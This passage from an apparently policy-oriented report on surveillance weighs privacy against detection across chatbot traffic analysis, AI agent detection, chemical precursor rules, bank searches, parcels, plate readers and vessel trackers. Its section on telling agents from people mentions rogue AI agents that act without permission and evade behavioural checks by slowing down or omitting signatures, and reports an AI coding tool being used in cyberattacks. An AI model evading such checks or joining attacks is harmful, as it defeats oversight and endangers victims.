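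That projection deserves more caution than the scores. The published figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations, so "no false alarms" means none among those. A single false alarm would have cut the projected precision from 100% to under 5% for an observer finding 20% of the conversations it was looking for. McDonald and Bar Or themselves call for a conservative interpretation. They also tested only one topic, using single questions under controlled conditions, and real traffic is messier. But they expect an observer with more data, or with several conversations from the same user, to do better.

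The researchers warned the companies in June 2025, before publishing. By that November, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced fixes, while some other providers had declined or not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random filler to each piece of the answer to disguise its length. Sending several pieces together also helps. On one model, filler lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers think this is probably enough to remove the practical risk from current techniques, though they don't rule out better ones.

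An authority could in principle use the same method to look for people asking chatbots about pathogens or explosives, without reading their conversations. It could describe the system as a search for dangerous topics in network traffic, but the system would be finding people who asked about those topics, some of whom may be law students. Even if it were perfectly accurate, it would not show whether any of them had a weapon.

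### Telling agents from people

Defenders also increasingly need to know whether a visitor is a person or an AI agent, a program that can browse, log in and use software by itself to carry out a task. Many agents run errands for ordinary customers, but others work for attackers, and a rogue AI system might operate without anyone's permission.

An agent can log in with a stolen password and use the same tools as the staff, without any malicious code for a signature to match. Its behaviour may still reveal it, for example if it opens forty pages in ten seconds or works through the night without a pause. These clues are proxies, and an agent can avoid them by slowing down and taking breaks. Backup programs and search engines also work fast and at night, so relying on speed alone would raise many false alarms.

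To use such clues, a website has to know how people behave, and it has to measure every visitor because it doesn't yet know which ones are machines. It may record how visitors move the mouse, type and scroll, which browser they use and whether they have visited before. As agents get better at imitating people, the measurements have to become more detailed. The people it mistakes for machines will be those whose behaviour looks mechanical, such as a blind visitor who navigates with a keyboard and a screen reader.

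This makes agents an unusually hard case for artifact sensing. A radiation detector responds to radiation whether or not anybody is nearby, but to identify something as not human, a defender has to compare it with humans, and so has to examine them too.

The company that runs the AI model is better placed to spot an attack, since it can see what its customers ask the model to do. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic had detected the campaign on its own service. Such monitoring can catch an attack that looks ordinary on the victim's network, but examining what customers do with the model is more intrusive than logging flows.

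Signed identification avoids some of this. The company operating an agent keeps a secret cryptographic key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each web request, and the website uses the public key to check that the request came from that company's agent. (These signatures are unrelated to the malware patterns above.) A site that recognises the signature can admit or refuse the agent without studying visitors' mouse movements. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025.

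But a rogue agent, or one run by an attacker, can leave the signature off. It then joins the unsigned visitors, nearly all of whom may be people, and the website has to go back to measuring those visitors. Signing separates honest agents from everyone else, which helps with managing traffic but does little to find an intruder.

A website could close that gap by requiring people to identify themselves too. Cryptography can limit what they reveal. An issuer could check once that somebody is a real person, and zero-knowledge proofs like those in Buterin's story could then let that person prove it to a website without giving a name. The issuer would still have to check everybody, though, and websites could shut out anyone without a credential. People could also lend or sell their credentials to an agent.

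Signed identification works best where no people should be connecting, as on a link between two data centres or between the pumps and controllers of a water plant. The operator can require a signature from every machine and refuse all other connections. Any unsigned connection is suspicious, so the operator can spot it without a record of normal human behaviour. An intruder who steals a valid key would still get through.

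## Purchases and shipments of bomb-making and drug-making chemicals

Many of the chemicals that go into homemade bombs and illegal drugs are legal, cheap and common. Finding a sack of fertiliser in a barn is therefore very weak evidence of a crime, whereas finding a known virus's code in network traffic is good evidence of an attack. Regulators call these chemicals *precursors*. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (2026) describes drug precursors as substances with legitimate commercial or industrial uses that can also go into illicit drugs.

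Even a sensor that identifies such a chemical perfectly may not distinguish a farmer's sack from a bomb-maker's, because the two can contain the same compound and differ only in what the buyers intend to do with it. To find the bomb-maker's sack, an authority has to ask who bought each one, what the buyer does for a living and whether his explanation makes sense. The floor-varnish maker in the warehouse example was this kind of buyer.

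Some drug precursors, known as "designer" precursors, have no known legitimate use outside research and innovation, and the European Commission has warned that criminal networks increasingly use them. Possessing one is suspicious in itself, so a government can ban the chemical and exempt laboratories. In November 2026, two European Parliament committees backed rules that include such bans by 85 votes to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). But criminals adopted these chemicals to get around controls on ordinary precursors, and they can presumably invent more.

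### The European rules on explosives precursors

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) divides the ingredients of homemade explosives into two lists. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use the *restricted* substances above a set concentration, unless their country runs a licensing scheme. They can freely buy the *reportable* substances, but sellers must report suspicious purchases of anything on either list.

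The concentration limits are the part of the regulation that comes closest to controlling the chemical without monitoring the buyer. Regulators look for a strength at which a product still works for its ordinary use but is much harder to turn into an explosive. A shop can then sell the weaker product without asking the customer anything. This doesn't work for every chemical or every use, so the rest of the system deals with people who need something stronger.

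Most countries don't allow the public any exceptions. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists prohibitions in 17 countries, including Norway, and licensing schemes in eight. Sweden licenses four substances and Portugal one. Before issuing a licence, the authority must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether they have a criminal record anywhere in the EU. A licence lasts three years at most. At each sale, the seller checks the buyer's identity and licence, and writes the amount sold on the licence.

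Businesses buy far more of these chemicals than the public does. When the Commission proposed restricting sulphuric acid in 2018, it estimated that only about 0.5% of the acid on the EU market went to the public. For business customers, the regulation relies on a *know-your-customer check*, which requires sellers to establish and record who the buyer is (some governments have considered the same duty for companies that rent out computing power). The seller must ask for the company representative's proof of identity, the company's trade, address and registration number, and the intended use of the chemical, and then judge whether that use fits the trade. The seller doesn't have to repeat the check for a year if the customer's orders stay much the same.

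Sellers must keep these records for 18 months and show them to inspectors or police who ask. The Commission had proposed a maximum of one year. In Sweden, *SFS 2025:1141* (Svensk författningssamling, 2025) allows the police, the security police, the civil defence agency and local councils, among others, to demand the records.

In the regulation's preamble, the European Union calls identifying all customers essential, partly because someone may build a bomb long after buying the chemical. It also acknowledges that collecting the data and passing on reports interfere with the right to private life, and it applies data protection law to both. The EU is more candid here than the US government is about EINSTEIN, where the government's position is that flow records contain no personal information.

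### What makes a customer suspicious

A transaction is suspicious under the regulation if there are reasonable grounds to think that the buyer means to make explosives illegally. Sellers have to consider all the circumstances, and especially whether the customer:

- seems unclear about what the chemical is for
- seems unfamiliar with that use, or can't explain it plausibly
- wants an unusual quantity, combination or concentration
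- won't prove his identity, his address or, where relevant, his business status
- insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

All but one of the signs of a suspicious transaction concern how the customer behaves, not the chemicals. A seller who finds a transaction suspicious has 24 hours to report it to a national contact point, with the customer's name if possible. The seller may refuse the sale but must still report the attempt, so a person who bought nothing can end up in a police file.

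Many innocent people would show one of these signs. A man collecting something for his neighbour may not know what it is for, and a beginner at a hobby may explain it badly. A bomb-maker who has rehearsed a story about his swimming pool might seem less suspicious than either. Still, a shop assistant can ask a follow-up question, and the answer gives her better evidence than a Sacramento analyst had from an electricity reading. She can also be prejudiced, and may judge the same answer differently depending on who gives it.

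Online marketplaces have the same duty to detect and report suspicious transactions, although the preamble states that this should not amount to general monitoring. A large website probably can't detect them without a good deal of general monitoring. No seller talks with the buyer in person, so the site has to look for odd combinations and quantities in orders, and it can't tell which orders are odd without examining the normal ones. The regulation does protect a marketplace from liability for a transaction it missed, as long as it had reasonable procedures in place.

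### Whether the European system works

The available evidence is thin. The *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (EU Monitor, 2018), which presents the Commission's case for the present rules, says countries had reported more suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts since the first version of the law took effect in 2013, but gives no figure. A rise could mean that more people were trying to make bombs or that shopkeepers had become more attentive. Working out the share of true alarms, as with the Sacramento lists, would also require knowing how many reports led to somebody who was making explosives.

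The Commission also found that fewer of these chemicals were on sale to the public, but that attackers had used homemade explosives in the vast majority of terrorist attacks in the EU, including those in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. Both findings can be true, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if more of the chemicals had been on sale.

Under the 2013 law, a country could let the public buy restricted chemicals as long as the shop registered each sale. The Commission concluded that registration "does not deter or prevent criminals from acquiring explosives precursors", and the new regulation abolished that option. It kept bans and licences, both of which can stop a sale. Even without the public registers, the Commission expected the amount of personal data to increase slightly overall, because sellers would have to verify that every transaction was legal.

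A fuller evaluation was due by 2 February 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019). The European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* describes a public consultation in spring 2025 that asked about effectiveness, costs and the effect on fundamental rights. The Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), a counter-terrorism plan published in February, confirmed that the regulation was under review and noted that instructions for homemade explosives were still circulating online.

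### Cold medicine in America

Researchers know much more about pseudoephedrine, a decongestant also used to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, US federal law has required shops to keep it behind the counter, ask buyers for photo identification and limit how much each person can buy per day and per month. Shops log the buyer's name and address, the product and the time of sale, and keep each entry for at least two years.

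With paper logs, a buyer who had reached the limit at one pharmacy could buy more at another. Most states now use the National Precursor Log Exchange, an electronic system paid for by medicine manufacturers. It adds up a person's purchases across all participating pharmacies and alerts the clerk to refuse any sale that would exceed the limit.

Blocking a sale can be kinder to the buyer than recording it. In 2009, the *Tribune-Star* of Terre Haute, Indiana, reported the arrest of Sally Harpold, a grandmother who had bought one box of cold medicine for her husband and, less than a week later, another for her adult daughter. The two boxes together exceeded the state's weekly limit. Police went through the pharmacy records and arrested her at home. If the second pharmacy had been able to see the first purchase, a clerk would have turned her away, and she probably would not have been arrested.

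GAO compared the states' approaches in *Drug Control* (2013). Police and other agencies recorded roughly 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004. The number fell to about 7,000 by 2007, after state and federal restrictions took effect, then climbed above 15,000 by 2010. One reason for the rise was "smurfing", in which a drug maker recruits many people to buy cold medicine, each within the legal limit, so that each purchase looks ordinary. GAO found that electronic tracking enforced the limits and helped police with investigations, but had not reduced the number of laboratory incidents.

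Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription. Incidents fell in both states, and GAO thought the requirement had probably contributed, although neighbouring states without the requirement also saw declines. Both states dropped the rule in 2022.

States restricted over-the-counter sales of pseudoephedrine at different times. In *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg (2014) compared states before and after their laws took effect and estimated that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. But they found no sign that people used less of the drug. Large producers, mostly in Mexico, could supply whatever the small American laboratories no longer made. After Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine too, those producers switched to other starting chemicals, which American pharmacies don't sell.

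An earlier intervention much further up the supply chain had a greater effect. In 1995, federal agents shut down two large precursor suppliers. Dobkin and Nicosia's *The War on Drugs* (2009) reports that in California the price of methamphetamine then tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. The agents achieved this without logging pharmacy customers. But the price returned to normal within four months, and most of the other measures were close to their old levels within 18 months.

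The pharmacy logs may still have been worthwhile. Home laboratories burn down houses and poison children, so a 36% reduction benefits the neighbours. But that is a much smaller benefit than ending the supply of a drug, and the logs record nearly everyone who buys the medicine. This kind of control might work better for bomb precursors, because a lone attacker who is refused a sale has no foreign cartel to take over production.

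### Searching bank and card records

Unlike a pharmacy log, which covers one ingredient, a bank's records cover almost everything a customer buys. American banks already have to check these records for signs of crime and send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The law protects a bank from being sued over a report.

The Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government investigated how far such searches had gone. Their staff report *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (March 2024) described material that FinCEN had shared with banks after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One document suggested searching customers' payment messages for terms such as "MAGA" and "Trump". Another, about detecting potential mass shooters and violent extremists,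 suggested searching by type of merchant and for the names of large outdoor and sports chains such as Cabela's and Dick's Sporting Goods. The committee also found a list of possible signs of extremism that included buying religious texts.

Current and former FBI officials told the committee that Bank of America had given the bureau, without a warrant or subpoena, a list of customers who had used its cards in the Washington area around the time of the attack. Customers who had ever bought a gun with one of the bank's cards were at the top. A senior FBI official told the committee that the bureau did not pursue the list, because a card payment in Washington gave no grounds for suspecting anyone.

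Bank of America replied that it had followed the law. The Treasury described its exchanges with banks as part of the effort to identify the attackers and prevent further violence around the presidential inauguration two weeks later. Both had an urgent and legitimate reason to look. What FinCEN circulated is much clearer than how many banks ran the suggested searches, and the committee's majority had a political interest in the subject. The documents are still damaging, because searches for "MAGA" and Cabela's find people who support a politician or have bought outdoor gear such as a tent.

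A second staff report, in December 2024, found that officials had searched FinCEN's database, which holds the reports banks file, more than three million times in 2023 without needing a warrant. Because the third-party doctrine still applies to bank records, any protection has to come from legislation.

### A code for gun shops

Card networks give each shop a four-digit merchant category code, which banks use for fees, rewards and spotting fraud. Gun shops used to share codes with sports shops and other retailers. In September 2022, the International Organization for Standardization approved a separate code for gun and ammunition shops, after Amalgamated Bank applied for one.

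Supporters hoped that banks would notice the spending that precedes some mass shootings. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin had reported in *How Banks Unwittingly Finance Mass Shootings* (2018) that the man who murdered 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016 put more than $26,000 on credit cards in the 12 days before the attack, much of it on guns and ammunition. Two days before the attack, he searched online to find out whether unusual card spending would be reported.

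The code shows only the kind of shop. A $900 payment might be for a rifle or for a safe to lock one in, and ammunition bought at a supermarket appears under the supermarket's code. Visa made this point when it agreed to adopt the code. A bank would therefore have to examine the customer more closely, looking at the pattern of their spending, including new credit cards and sudden large purchases. Large purchases by collectors and competitive shooters are also far more common than mass shootings, so nearly all alarms would be false.

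States have passed opposing laws on the merchant category code for gun shops. California required card networks to make the code available by July 2024 and ensure gun shops were using it by May 2025, and Colorado and New York passed similar laws. More than a dozen other states, including Florida and Texas, have restricted or banned it. Visa, Mastercard and other networks had paused their plans in March 2023 because of the conflict. Legislators on both sides accept that the type of shop reveals something about its customers, but disagree about whether banks should act on that information.

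### Parcels

A buyer can avoid local shops by ordering from abroad, which leaves customs officers to find the chemical in the post. They can examine the parcel or the information about it.

*Advance electronic data* is the information that a postal service or courier sends to customs before a parcel arrives. It typically includes the sender's and recipient's names and addresses, a description of the contents, the weight and the declared value. Private couriers have long had to supply it for parcels entering the United States. A 2018 law extended this requirement to the Postal Service, which had received this data for only about 36% of international packages in 2017, according to a Senate subcommittee's *Combatting the Opioid Crisis* (2018).

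Software compares the data with watchlists and earlier seizures. It might select a parcel because the sender's address has appeared on a seized package, because the recipient has received several parcels from the same seller, or because a box labeled "phone cases" weighs far too much. The weight check concerns only the parcel, but the other two require records of who has been sending things to whom. US customs can keep its targeting records for 15 years.

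The Senate subcommittee's investigation shows how useful and revealing such records are. Its staff found six online sellers of fentanyl and traced about $230,000 in payments to them from more than 300 people in the United States. By combining payment and shipping records, and without having to open a parcel, the staff identified seven people who had died of fentanyl-related overdoses after dealing with one of the sellers.

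Officers can scan a parcel without using anyone's name. An X-ray image shows the shapes and densities of what is inside, including innocent belongings. A trained dog or a chemical detector reveals much less, and for fentanyl it comes close to a search that detects only contraband, although a legal medical shipment could also set it off. But international mail brings hundreds of millions of packages, far more than officers can test individually, so they often use the advance data to decide which ones to test. The detector itself collects no personal information, but it is then used on parcels that somebody picked because of the people on the label, a problem the FBI's radiation vans also had.

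Scanning every parcel would not be enough to monitor dual-use chemicals. The scanner would correctly identify a legal substance, but an officer would have to read the label to see whether the parcel was going to a school laboratory or a flat. Scanning helps when the label is false, because it can show that a parcel labelled "phone cases" contains a chemical, but the officer still needs to know who ordered it.

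### Blocking a sale or keeping a register

The rules on sales differ in how much somebody has to remember in order to enforce them.

| Rule | What the system must remember | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|
| No sales to the public | Nothing about refused customers | Pose as a business |
| A limit on each purchase | Nothing | Go back the next day |
| A limit on each month's purchases | Each buyer's total for that month | Send friends |
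| A register of all buyers | Every purchase, for as long as the law requires | Send friends, or use a false name |

The first two rules come closest to controlling the chemical without monitoring the buyer. A shop can refuse to sell a strong acid to the public, or limit each sale to one bottle, without learning anyone's name. A monthly limit requires some way to recognise returning customers, but not necessarily a central database. With the European licence, the seller writes the amount on it, so the buyer carries the record. But the EU also makes the seller keep the customer's details for 18 months, which removes much of the privacy benefit.

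The best argument for a register is that it can expose smurfing, in which many people each buy a legal amount. Limits on individual purchases can't stop this, but an investigator who can see everyone's purchases may notice that the same 20 people visit the same pharmacies on the same afternoons. To find them, the investigator has to compare the movements of all customers, including those who are just treating a cold. Even so, GAO's findings suggest that the smurfs outpaced the investigators.

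American pharmacies need only a month of records to enforce the monthly limit on cold medicine purchases, but the law makes them keep two years' worth so that investigators can use the rest. Keeping records that long may be justified for explosives, because a bomb-maker can wait a long time before using what he bought. It is harder to justify for cold medicine, because most methamphetamine comes from producers who have never relied on American pharmacies.

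## Number plates, fishing boats and drones: three ways of recording where vehicles go

A pharmacy has to ask customers for identification, but every car already displays a number that police can look up. A camera with the right software can record where a car was and when, and the vehicle register supplies the owner's name. Some fishing boats and most drones heavier than 250 grams now transmit their own positions automatically. All of these records describe a vehicle, and how much they reveal about the person in charge of it varies a great deal with the design of the system and the law that governs it.

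### Checking a plate and deleting it

German police have used plate readers that keep very little data. A camera photographs each passing car, software reads the plate, and a computer compares it with a list of wanted vehicles. The computer alerts an officer if the plate is on the list and deletes the plate number if it isn't.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) ruled in 2008 that this does not affect the rights of a driver whose plate is not on the list, but reversed that position in 2018. Both cases concerned the right to *informational self-determination*, which the court derives from the German constitution and which protects people against the state collecting and using their personal data.

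In the first decision, BVerfG's *Automatisierte Erfassung von Kraftfahrzeugkennzeichen* (2008), car owners challenged police laws in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein. Hesse's government explained that comparing a plate took about one second. The reader's temporary memory held at most nine plates, so new plates soon overwrote old ones, and nobody could recover the old ones.

The court accepted that a plate can be personal data even though anyone in the street can read it. But it saw no danger to a driver if the computer compared the plate at once and found no match, provided that both the law and the technology ensured that the data stayed anonymous and was immediately erased without a trace. Officials would then have nothing to misuse, so the check did not interfere with the driver's rights.

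The car owners won anyway, because neither law specified what police could use a match for. The lists available to Hesse's police contained 2.7 million plates, many of them from missing or uninsured cars, and the court thought that a search limited to such cars would reveal little about anyone's life. But the lists also covered cars that police wanted to observe secretly, which the owners said accounted for 14% of Hesse's matches. Police could combine these matches into a profile of a driver's movements, or note who had parked near a political meeting. The court declared both laws void.

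In the second case, a man with homes in Bavaria and Austria asked the courts to stop Bavaria from reading his number plates. The Federal Administrative Court reasoned that the plate readers could not interfere with his rights because his plate wasn't on any list, so it declined to consider whether Bavaria's law was constitutional.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) overturned that ruling and abandoned the 2008 view of non-hits. The court still held that a computer can pick up data by accident and discard them without interfering with anyone's rights. But police check unlisted cars deliberately, because they can find the wanted ones only by checking every car that passes. Each plate number can be traced to a particular person, and drivers may continue unhindered only because the police list contains nothing about them. The court held that people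 in a free society should be able to travel "without having to prove their integrity as law-abiding citizens".

The judges contrasted this with a speed camera, which measures every car's speed but records a plate only when the driver is speeding, so it collects no personal data about other drivers.

In 2018 the court said that deletion still significantly reduced the seriousness of the interference, but that police now had to justify the check. They need a specific reason for using the readers, an aim of considerable importance, and a list limited to that aim. The court found several parts of Bavaria's law unconstitutional and gave the legislature until the end of 2019 to fix most of them. According to Verfassungsblog's *Zwischen modernem Sicherheitsrecht und klassischem Polizeirecht* (2019), the new decision treats plate checks as much more intrusive but changes little about the consequences.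 The 2008 judgment had already forbidden police to use the readers everywhere or without a reason.

### Whether a deleted check harms anyone

The 2008 view is hard to dispute when applied to one driver on one day. If her plate number is deleted after a second, it can't cause her embarrassment later, and no official can look it up.

Sven Lüders, who ran a German civil liberties group, objected to the 2008 ruling in *Kennzeichenfahndung vorerst gestoppt*. He imagined the same method used with cameras that film all passers-by and a computer that compares their faces with pictures of wanted criminals. He argued that many people would avoid such places, and so would lose some freedom of movement even if the system deleted the images of their faces. This is plausible, partly because passers-by cannot see whether the computer deletes anything.

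The better argument for the 2018 ruling is that police can change the list, as DHS can change EINSTEIN's signatures. Police could use the cameras that now find stolen cars to find people who attended a rally. Unlisted drivers can't see the list, and under the Federal Administrative Court's reasoning an innocent driver could not even get a court to examine the law behind it. So although a scan that matches nothing and is deleted does almost no harm by itself, there is still good reason to make the police justify the check.

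This reasoning may allow artifact sensing. A radiation detector at a border is more like the speed camera than the plate reader, because an officer identifies a traveller only after the detector raises an alarm. A plate reader identifies every car and then discards most of the identities. The court also said that checks on risky activities or special sources of danger may not need specific grounds, because the people involved have a special responsibility to the public. It gave searches for uninsured cars as a possible example.

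### Keeping every plate for weeks

American police generally keep records of the plates that match nothing. Many use cameras from Flock Safety, a private company whose customers can search one another's records. The city of Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 of these cameras, and two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued to stop the city from using them. *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026) describes the system in enough detail to compare it with Bavaria's.

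| | Bavaria | Norfolk |
|---|---|---|
| What the system records | Plate, place, date, time and direction | Plate, place and time, plus the car's make, type, colour and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers |
| What happens to a plate that matches nothing | The computer deletes it at once | The system generally keeps it for 21 days |
| What police can find out later about an unlisted car | Nothing | Where the cameras saw it during those 21 days |

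A bumper sticker can help police find a car when a witness didn't catch the plate. It can also reveal how the owner votes.

The cameras photographed one resident's car about 475 times in four and a half months and the other's about 325 times. On average, the system matched their full plates two or three times a day. At that rate, it would hold about 40 to 60 sightings of each car at any moment. Police had never looked up either of them outside the lawsuit.

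The city argued that people whom police had never looked up had suffered no injury and could not sue. Judge Mark Davis disagreed about the photographing and storing, a position close to the German court's in 2018. But he ruled for the city on the main question. Drawing on *Carpenter* and Rehnquist's warning about dragnet surveillance in *Knotts*, Davis asked whether the cameras revealed the whole of a person's movements. The 176 cameras are grouped in 75 clusters and cover a very small share of Norfolk's roads. Davis thought such a system could become unconstitutional at some point, but "not today".

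Police in Norfolk have used the system to find stolen cars, missing people and vehicles that left the scene of violent crimes. But a police chief in Kansas used it to look up the cars of his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend 228 times. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched cameras across the country for a woman and had given the reason that she "had an abortion". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records that EFF later published showed that his deputies had opened a death investigation concerning the fetus. 404 Media also found thousands of searches by local police that appeared to concern immigration.

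Mistaken matches can be dangerous as well. NYU Law's brief in the Norfolk case (2026) cites a $1.9 million settlement with a family in Colorado. Police there held a woman and four girls at gunpoint in 2020 because her car's plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from another state. In Bavaria, an officer has to compare the photograph with the listed plate before police act. A similar check in Colorado that also covered the type of vehicle would have taken seconds.

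### American courts disagree

In October 2026, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, ruled against a deputy who had looked up a car without a warrant. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports her finding that he had no apparent reason for the search except the car's California plate. The search returned more than fifty sightings in several states over a month. Hill called the Flock cameras "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and suppressed the evidence.

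A man in Alabama accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex then asked for the same result, and Judge Bill Lewis refused in November. According to Sanders, Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and relied on the *Knotts* principle that movements on public roads aren't private.

Commentators disagree about where the legal challenges to plate readers are heading. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) considered further challenges unlikely to succeed, and Davis noted that nearly every court had so far held that police can search plate databases without a warrant. Soyfer and Frommer, the Norfolk residents' lawyers, have taken their case to the federal appeals court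 in Richmond (*Opening Brief of Appellants*, 2026). A federal appeals court in Chicago has also taken up a case on Illinois's plate readers (Bilyk, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license*, 2026).

In Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), the law professor Orin Kerr argues that the only coherent rules for judges are that looking up a car on public roads always counts as a search or that it never does. If the answer depended on the number of cameras in a town, police could install just under the limit. This is a serious problem for Davis's approach, under which Norfolk can't know how many more cameras would be too many.

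The amount of data doesn't explain the disagreement either. The Oklahoma deputy received about as many sightings as Norfolk would hold on each of the two residents, though his covered several states. The difference was that he had actually looked somebody up, apparently without a good reason.

Legislatures can set limits that would look arbitrary in a court judgment. In 2025, Virginia cut the retention period from 30 days to 21 and stopped its police from sharing the data with agencies in other states. The limit does not apply to records that officers have already downloaded. New Hampshire goes much further and gives police three minutes to delete plates that match nothing. Its police can still catch a stolen car as it passes, but they can't look up last week's journeys when they discover a crime late. Deleting the records hinders those investigations, but it also protects the privacy of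 everyone else.

### Lobster boats in Maine

Maine requires federal lobster permit holders to carry a tracking device on their boats. While a boat is moving, the device records its position every minute, accurate to within 100 metres. The device must stay on whenever the boat is in the water, including at the dock and on private trips. A full day at sea could produce 1,440 readings, twice as many as Google's Location History collected in a day.

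The requirement comes from a commission of Atlantic coast states and is mainly meant to protect North Atlantic right whales, which get entangled in fishing lines. Regulators also want the data to estimate lobster stocks, plan offshore energy projects and enforce fishing rules. No one designed the system to investigate the fishermen's private lives, but they object that it records their private trips and that the location of their traps is a valuable trade secret.

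Frank Thompson and four other lobstermen sued in January 2024. Maine conceded that the tracking was a search, but relied on an exception that lets the government inspect businesses in *closely regulated industries* without a warrant. The theory is that anyone who enters a trade with a long history of government oversight accepts less privacy. In a 2015 case about hotel registers, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels. Lower courts have applied the exception to other industries.

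Even in such an industry, an inspection scheme must meet three conditions: the government has a substantial interest in the regulation, inspections without a warrant are necessary to it, and the rules adequately substitute for a warrant by giving notice and limiting officials' discretion. On 18 November 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held in *Thompson v. Wilson* that Maine's rule met all three.

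Both sides agreed that conserving lobsters is a substantial interest. Thompson suggested that Maine could track boats only when they were fishing in federal waters, or record their positions less often. The court replied that these alternatives would also be warrantless searches. The necessity test required Maine to show that it needed to search without warrants, but not that it had chosen the least intrusive way to do so.

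The court thought automation helped Maine's case on the third condition, because a device that treats every boat alike gives officials no discretion to single out one captain. The judges admitted that constant tracking tested the limits of earlier rulings, but the devices report only time and position, and lobstermen can work at any hour. They distinguished *Carpenter* and similar cases because those concerned criminal investigations.

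The point about discretion is valid but limited. It answers the complaint about the FBI's radiation vans, which went to addresses that somebody had picked, but an official can still decide later whose track to examine, and why. The court did not consider that stage because both parties had treated the tracking itself as the search. Norfolk's number plate cameras also photograph everyone alike, but the trouble with such cameras elsewhere has come from lookups of the stored records.

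The court also did not decide whether lobster fishing is a closely regulated industry. Thompson had conceded in the lower court that it is, and the appeals judges refused to let him withdraw the concession.

Thompson's petition to the Supreme Court, quoted by inversecondemnation (2026), argued that a compulsory tracker on a private boat is a trespass, the same ground that five justices had relied on in *Jones*. The Court's docket for *Thompson v. Wilson* (2026) shows that Maine waived its right to reply and that the Court asked for a response anyway, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The Court denied the petition on 5 October 2026, which leaves the appeals court's ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. Maine can therefore track some 1,200 permit holders, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026).

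Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could now copy Maine and impose constant tracking on any closely regulated industry. The ruling is a weaker precedent than this suggests, because Thompson conceded the "closely regulated" label, which the next industry can dispute. But the warning is fair for industries that clearly qualify, since the ruling sets no obvious limit on how often a tracker may report.

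### Charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico

Two years earlier, the federal appeals court in New Orleans had rejected a similar rule. *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023) concerned charter boats, which take paying customers out to fish. A federal agency had required the owners to install trackers at their own expense. The trackers recorded each boat's position at least once an hour, on both private and commercial trips.

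The court struck the requirement down mainly because the federal fisheries statute did not authorise it. It also found that the agency had not properly addressed boat owners' privacy objections or shown that the benefits justified the cost. The court did not decide the constitutional question, but it said the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment" and doubted that the exception for closely regulated industries covered charter boats.

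The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Gulf case depended on a federal agency's powers, whereas Maine was applying a state rule, and Thompson had conceded a point that the charter captains had not. The rulings still show how much the argument from consent depends on exactly what a permit holder has agreed to.

A lobsterman can avoid the tracker only by giving up his federal permit, and perhaps much of his income with it. Consent is still a reasonable basis for tracking him while he fishes, because the permit lets him take lobsters that belong to nobody in particular, and other people have an interest in how many he takes and where. But consent is a poor basis for recording a Sunday outing with his family. Maine replies that fishermen who could switch the device off might do so when it suited them and distort the data. That is a good reason to record every trip, but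 it doesn't justify keeping the tracks that show no fishing, which Maine could delete once it had checked them.

### Drones that broadcast their pilots' positions

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most registered drones in the United States to broadcast a signal called Remote ID. At least once a second during flight, the drone transmits an identification number, its position, altitude and speed, and the location of the pilot's controller. Anyone nearby can pick up the signal with a suitable phone. The signal does not contain a name, but the FAA can match the number to its register of owners and help the police do so.

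A drone's pilot is not on board, so the drone's position shows only roughly where the pilot is. The FAA included the location of the controls in the broadcast because an officer who sees a drone over an airport needs to find the person flying it. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead. If the pilot has walked away since take-off, the module reveals less about his location and is less useful to the officer.

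In 2019, the FAA proposed that drones also send the same information over the internet to private companies, which would have kept it for six months. After objections, the FAA dropped this requirement and kept only the local broadcast. An officer standing near the drone could find the pilot under either design, but only the original would have created an archive of where everybody had flown.

This difference mattered in *RaceDayQuads v. FAA* (2022), in which the drone pilot Tyler Brennan and his racing-drone shop argued that Remote ID amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them. The judges reasoned that pilots nearly always fly in public, so they can't reasonably expect to keep their location private while a drone is in the air. They also noted that the rule doesn't make owners' personal details public or provide for storing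 the broadcasts for officials to search later. Brennan had challenged the rule as a whole, and the court left room for a pilot to bring a narrower case if the government misused the data.

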